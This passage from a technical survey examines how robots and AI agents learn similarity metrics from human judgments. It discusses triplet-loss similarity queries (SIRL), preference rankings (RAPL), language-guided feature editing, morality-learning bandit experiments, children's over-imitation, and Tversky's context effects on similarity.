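Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, applied this kind of question, called a similarity query, to robot movements. A person watches three movements and picks the two most similar. A network $\phi$ turns each movement $\xi$ into a vector, and the distance between two movements is $d(\xi_1,\xi_2) = \lVert\phi(\xi_1)-\phi(\xi_2)\rVert^2$. Training then minimizes the triplet loss:

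$$L(A,P,N) = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

$A$ and $P$ are the two movements the person paired, $N$ is the one left over, and $\alpha$ is a margin. The loss is zero when $N$ is at least $\alpha$ farther from $A$ than $P$ is. Bobu and colleagues add the same loss with $A$ and $P$ swapped, since neither has a special role.

Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. The mug passes to the left of the laptop in the first movement and to the right in the second. The third movement is almost the same as the first, but the mug passes over a corner of the laptop. The person pairs the first two. An untrained network that responds mostly to the shape of the path might assign the movements the numbers 0, 3 and 1. With a margin of 1, the loss is (9 − 1 + 1) + (9 − 4 + 1) = 15. If training changes the numbers to 0, 1 and 3, both terms are zero.

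One answer doesn't show why the person paired those movements. The reason could have been the laptop, the height of the mug or the speed, so the network needs many queries to tell which. Once the network has a good representation, the designer can learn a particular person's reward by asking them to compare movements and choose the one they prefer.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people, who compared movements by four features such as the distance from a laptop. On a simulated arm, each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the network had to discover which aspects mattered. With 1,000 queries, its representation predicted the four features better than representations learned from preferences or without human input, and it led to more accurate rewards. With 100 queries, it was no better than chance at predicting preferences unless the researchers first trained the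 network to compress and reconstruct movements. A randomly initialized network often beat networks trained on preferences, apparently because the preference-trained networks had learned features that happened to correlate with the preferences in training.

Ten people each answered 100 similarity queries about how an arm moved near a table and a laptop. The representation trained on their answers predicted the two relevant distances about twice as well as a random network did. It also predicted people's preferences better, including those of a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. The gain was much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers compared the method only with the random network.

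The participants, most of whom had technical backgrounds, had also been told beforehand which two features mattered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' representation. Their study therefore shows that a network can recover priorities people have been given, but it doesn't show that similarity queries can reveal priorities nobody has mentioned. Some participants struggled to pair the movements when one feature matched and the other didn't. They then had to weigh the features against each other, which is the judgment the designer was hoping to collect separately.

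### Ranking attempts by preference

RAPL, a method from Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, infers similarity from users' preferences. The user ranks three videos by how much they like them. If they rank video $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the method counts $j$ as more similar to $i$ than $k$ is. It then tunes an image encoder so that distances between videos agree with these rankings. The agent earns a reward for matching a preferred video, and optimal transport in the tuned encoder's space measures the match. The paper is the extended version of *What Matters to You?*.

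The rankings bring the metric closer to what people value, because an attempt that looks unusual but pleases the user ends up near the preferred one. But they also tie the metric to that user, so someone who disagreed with RAPL's user might need a new encoder. Bobu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a representation that people with different preferences could share.

In simulation, Tian and colleagues gave RAPL 150 rankings from a simulated user who wanted a robot arm to push objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. The arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. With only 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time. No baseline got much above 10%. Several baselines used the same optimal-transport reward with other encoders, so nearly all of the difference from RAPL came from the encoder rather than the matching rule. Zhu and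 colleagues' survey found that the field rarely separates the two.

Another baseline used the same 150 rankings to predict the reward directly. Its network responded to the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's responded mainly to the objects and the goal. In a simpler task with an off-limits zone, an encoder trained to track progress had learned to compare only progress toward the goal, so it gave high rewards to a robot that approached the goal through the zone.

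In an experiment with a real robot, Tian and colleagues collected 20 human rankings per task. They used RAPL's reward to generate 200 more, then trained an existing policy on the generated rankings. The table gives the share of 15 test situations in which the user approved of the robot's behavior.

| Preference | Before | Direct, 20 rankings | Direct, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
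|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cup by its handle | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Hold the bag of chips by its edge | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only one or two attempts, so the table doesn't show that RAPL beats ranking by hand. RAPL's advantage over direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is much larger and appears in all three tasks. This advantage matters in practice because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, by the researchers' estimate.

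### Asking for less, or asking in words

Other researchers try to reduce the number of questions further. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts with a few preference labels and spreads them to unlabeled attempts that are similar according to a pretrained video model. Which attempts share a label therefore depends on how that model represents similarity. Dennler (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, learned features from what 25 people chose to explore while designing signals for a small robot, and tested them with 42 others. The participants didn't have to answer extra questions, because their choices already showed which behaviors they found interesting and which seemed irrelevant.

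A user can also say what matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that demonstrations show robots how to behave but not why. In its main example, a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the robot's list of features by adding distance from the laptop, broadening that feature to cover all electronics, and removing an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot still learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

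The paper compares this method with an earlier one that can only add features. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, the earlier method scored 1.00 when the list lacked a feature and 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Written features are easier to inspect than an encoder. But the user mentioned only a laptop, and the language model extended the concern to a phone or a calculator.

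### Similar actions and moral scores

People who judge two actions to be similar may also judge them to be about equally right or wrong. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether an agent that shares people's sense of similarity learns their values faster and makes fewer bad choices while learning.

The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. Two hundred people rated the similarity of the actions, covering all 1,225 pairs, and other people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100. The agent then faced a bandit task, in which it repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for its pick. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, and each reward was the action's morality score plus a little noise. Afterwards, it chose among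 the other 25 without further learning.

The agent predicted the score of an untried action from the scores of similar actions, using fixed similarity values. In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues replaced people's similarity ratings with a measure of how close the actions' descriptions were in length. By that measure, stealing the quarter (38 characters) is closer to buying a coffee (47) than to refusing to pay a taxi driver (55), so a penalty for the theft lowers the agent's predicted score for buying coffee more than its predicted score for refusing to pay. In the table, a choice is bad if the action scored below 50.

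| Similarity used | Score to learn | Average while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human ratings | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Similarity as judged by people was far better for learning morality, and similarity in length was somewhat better for learning length, at least on the training actions. The best similarity metric depends on what the agent has to learn, as Goodman's luggage example suggests.

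Wynn and colleagues also took similarity tables from 20 language and embedding models and measured each model's representational alignment, meaning how well its similarities correlated with people's. Even the best, GPT-4, reached only 0.40. On new actions, models with higher alignment tended to have higher average morality scores (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer bad choices (−0.69). Shifting a model's similarities gradually toward the human ones also improved results, so the correlation isn't only due to some models being better in general.

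The evidence for safety during learning is weaker. For morality and three of the nine other values tested, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices in that phase. Wynn and colleagues found that many of these were just below the cutoff of 50, and that severely bad choices became rarer. Performance on new actions improved for every value except difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

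One paper calls representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values safely. The similarity table groups theft with fare-dodging, but the agent can learn only from the rewards that both are wrong. If theft had been rewarded, the same table would have led the agent to dodge fares too.

### What children copy

Experiments show that human imitators can have surprising priorities. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps, such as pushing the stick into a hole in the top, had no effect on the reward. When the box was opaque, both groups copied these steps. When it was transparent and the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the children mostly kept copying them.

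Psychologists call this over-imitation and have found it in many later experiments. Derek Lyons and colleagues reported in 2007 that children copied useless steps even after being told to leave them out. But in a 2015 study, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found much less of it among children of the Aka, a foraging people in Central Africa. Children may copy useless steps because they think the steps are necessary for some hidden reason, or because they see them as the proper way to do things.

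György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király found more selective imitation in 2002. Fourteen-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that the infants took the blanket to explain the odd action, and so had no reason to copy it when their own hands were free.

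Other researchers have reproduced this difference but dispute the explanation. Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy what they can map onto their own movements. An infant needs to lean on its hands to bend down to the lamp, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table. Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracted the infants. So the experiment is uncertain evidence that infants reason about intent.

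If a person opens a door with an elbow because both hands are full, a robot with a free gripper should probably use the handle. A metric that compares only movements favors using the elbow. Someone answering similarity queries could correct this if the video shows that the person's hands are full. But if the respondent cares about doing things the proper way, their answers could also preserve steps that achieve nothing.

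### The answer depends on the question

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgments change with the alternatives people are given. When he asked people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. With Norway on the list, people presumably noticed that Sweden is Nordic. In a similarity query about three movements, the third can likewise change which features people use to compare the other two.

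Tversky proposed that people weigh shared features against distinctive ones:

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A\setminus B) - \beta f(B\setminus A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out. If $a$ is a copy and $b$ the demonstration, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for additions and $\beta$ the penalty for omissions. The two can differ, as they do under either direction of KL. The distance in the triplet loss is the same in both directions. It therefore treats a copy that adds a spill to a clean demonstration as exactly as far off as a clean copy of a demonstration with a spill.

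Some newer models include the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of three images people will pick as the odd one out when a fourth image is also in view. In one example, the three images showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, leaving two vehicles. With a picture of a deer in view, people picked the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals. Letting the context image change the weights improved accuracy by up to 15%.

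The person who designs the study also chooses what to ask about. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) describes a dataset of similarity judgments on clips of two people interacting. Participants were told to "focus on what the people are doing". By that standard, a hug at a wedding is similar to a hug at a funeral. Participants told to focus on mood would probably judge the two hugs less similar.

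Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, make this choice explicit by naming an aspect, such as color or pose, in every question. They collected about a million judgments on which of three images differed most. Even with the aspect named, they report that two answers agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They calculated this by drawing twice from about five votes per question, so they sometimes drew the same person's vote both times. Without those cases, two different people agree roughly 59% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the images hard to compare, so people may agree more often about ordinary scenes.

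A model that Wang and colleagues trained on the judgments agreed with a randomly chosen rater about 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing model. It still mixed up some aspects. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of anything else. They also caution that a vision-language model proposed the aspects, so the questions omit any aspect that model can't detect.

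Averaging the answers of people who disagree can produce a metric that suits none of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users with similar preferences and learns a separate reward for each group. But all the groups share one encoder, which learns by predicting how the robot's situation changes after each action. If the encoder drops a feature that only one group cares about, that group's reward can't include it.

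The choice of raters matters too. Wynn and colleagues used English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Wang and colleagues say their own raters don't represent all viewers. Fleisher's objection about the shared biases of fairness arbiters also applies to these raters.

People may also judge similarity by features they don't value. Someone might group a robot's movements by the color of its gripper, which is easy to see in a video, without caring about the color. Preference rankings avoid that problem, but like similarity judgments, they can't capture something people value if the video doesn't show it. A viewer can't see that a robot is gripping a cup almost hard enough to crack it, so neither method would train the metric to penalize the grip.
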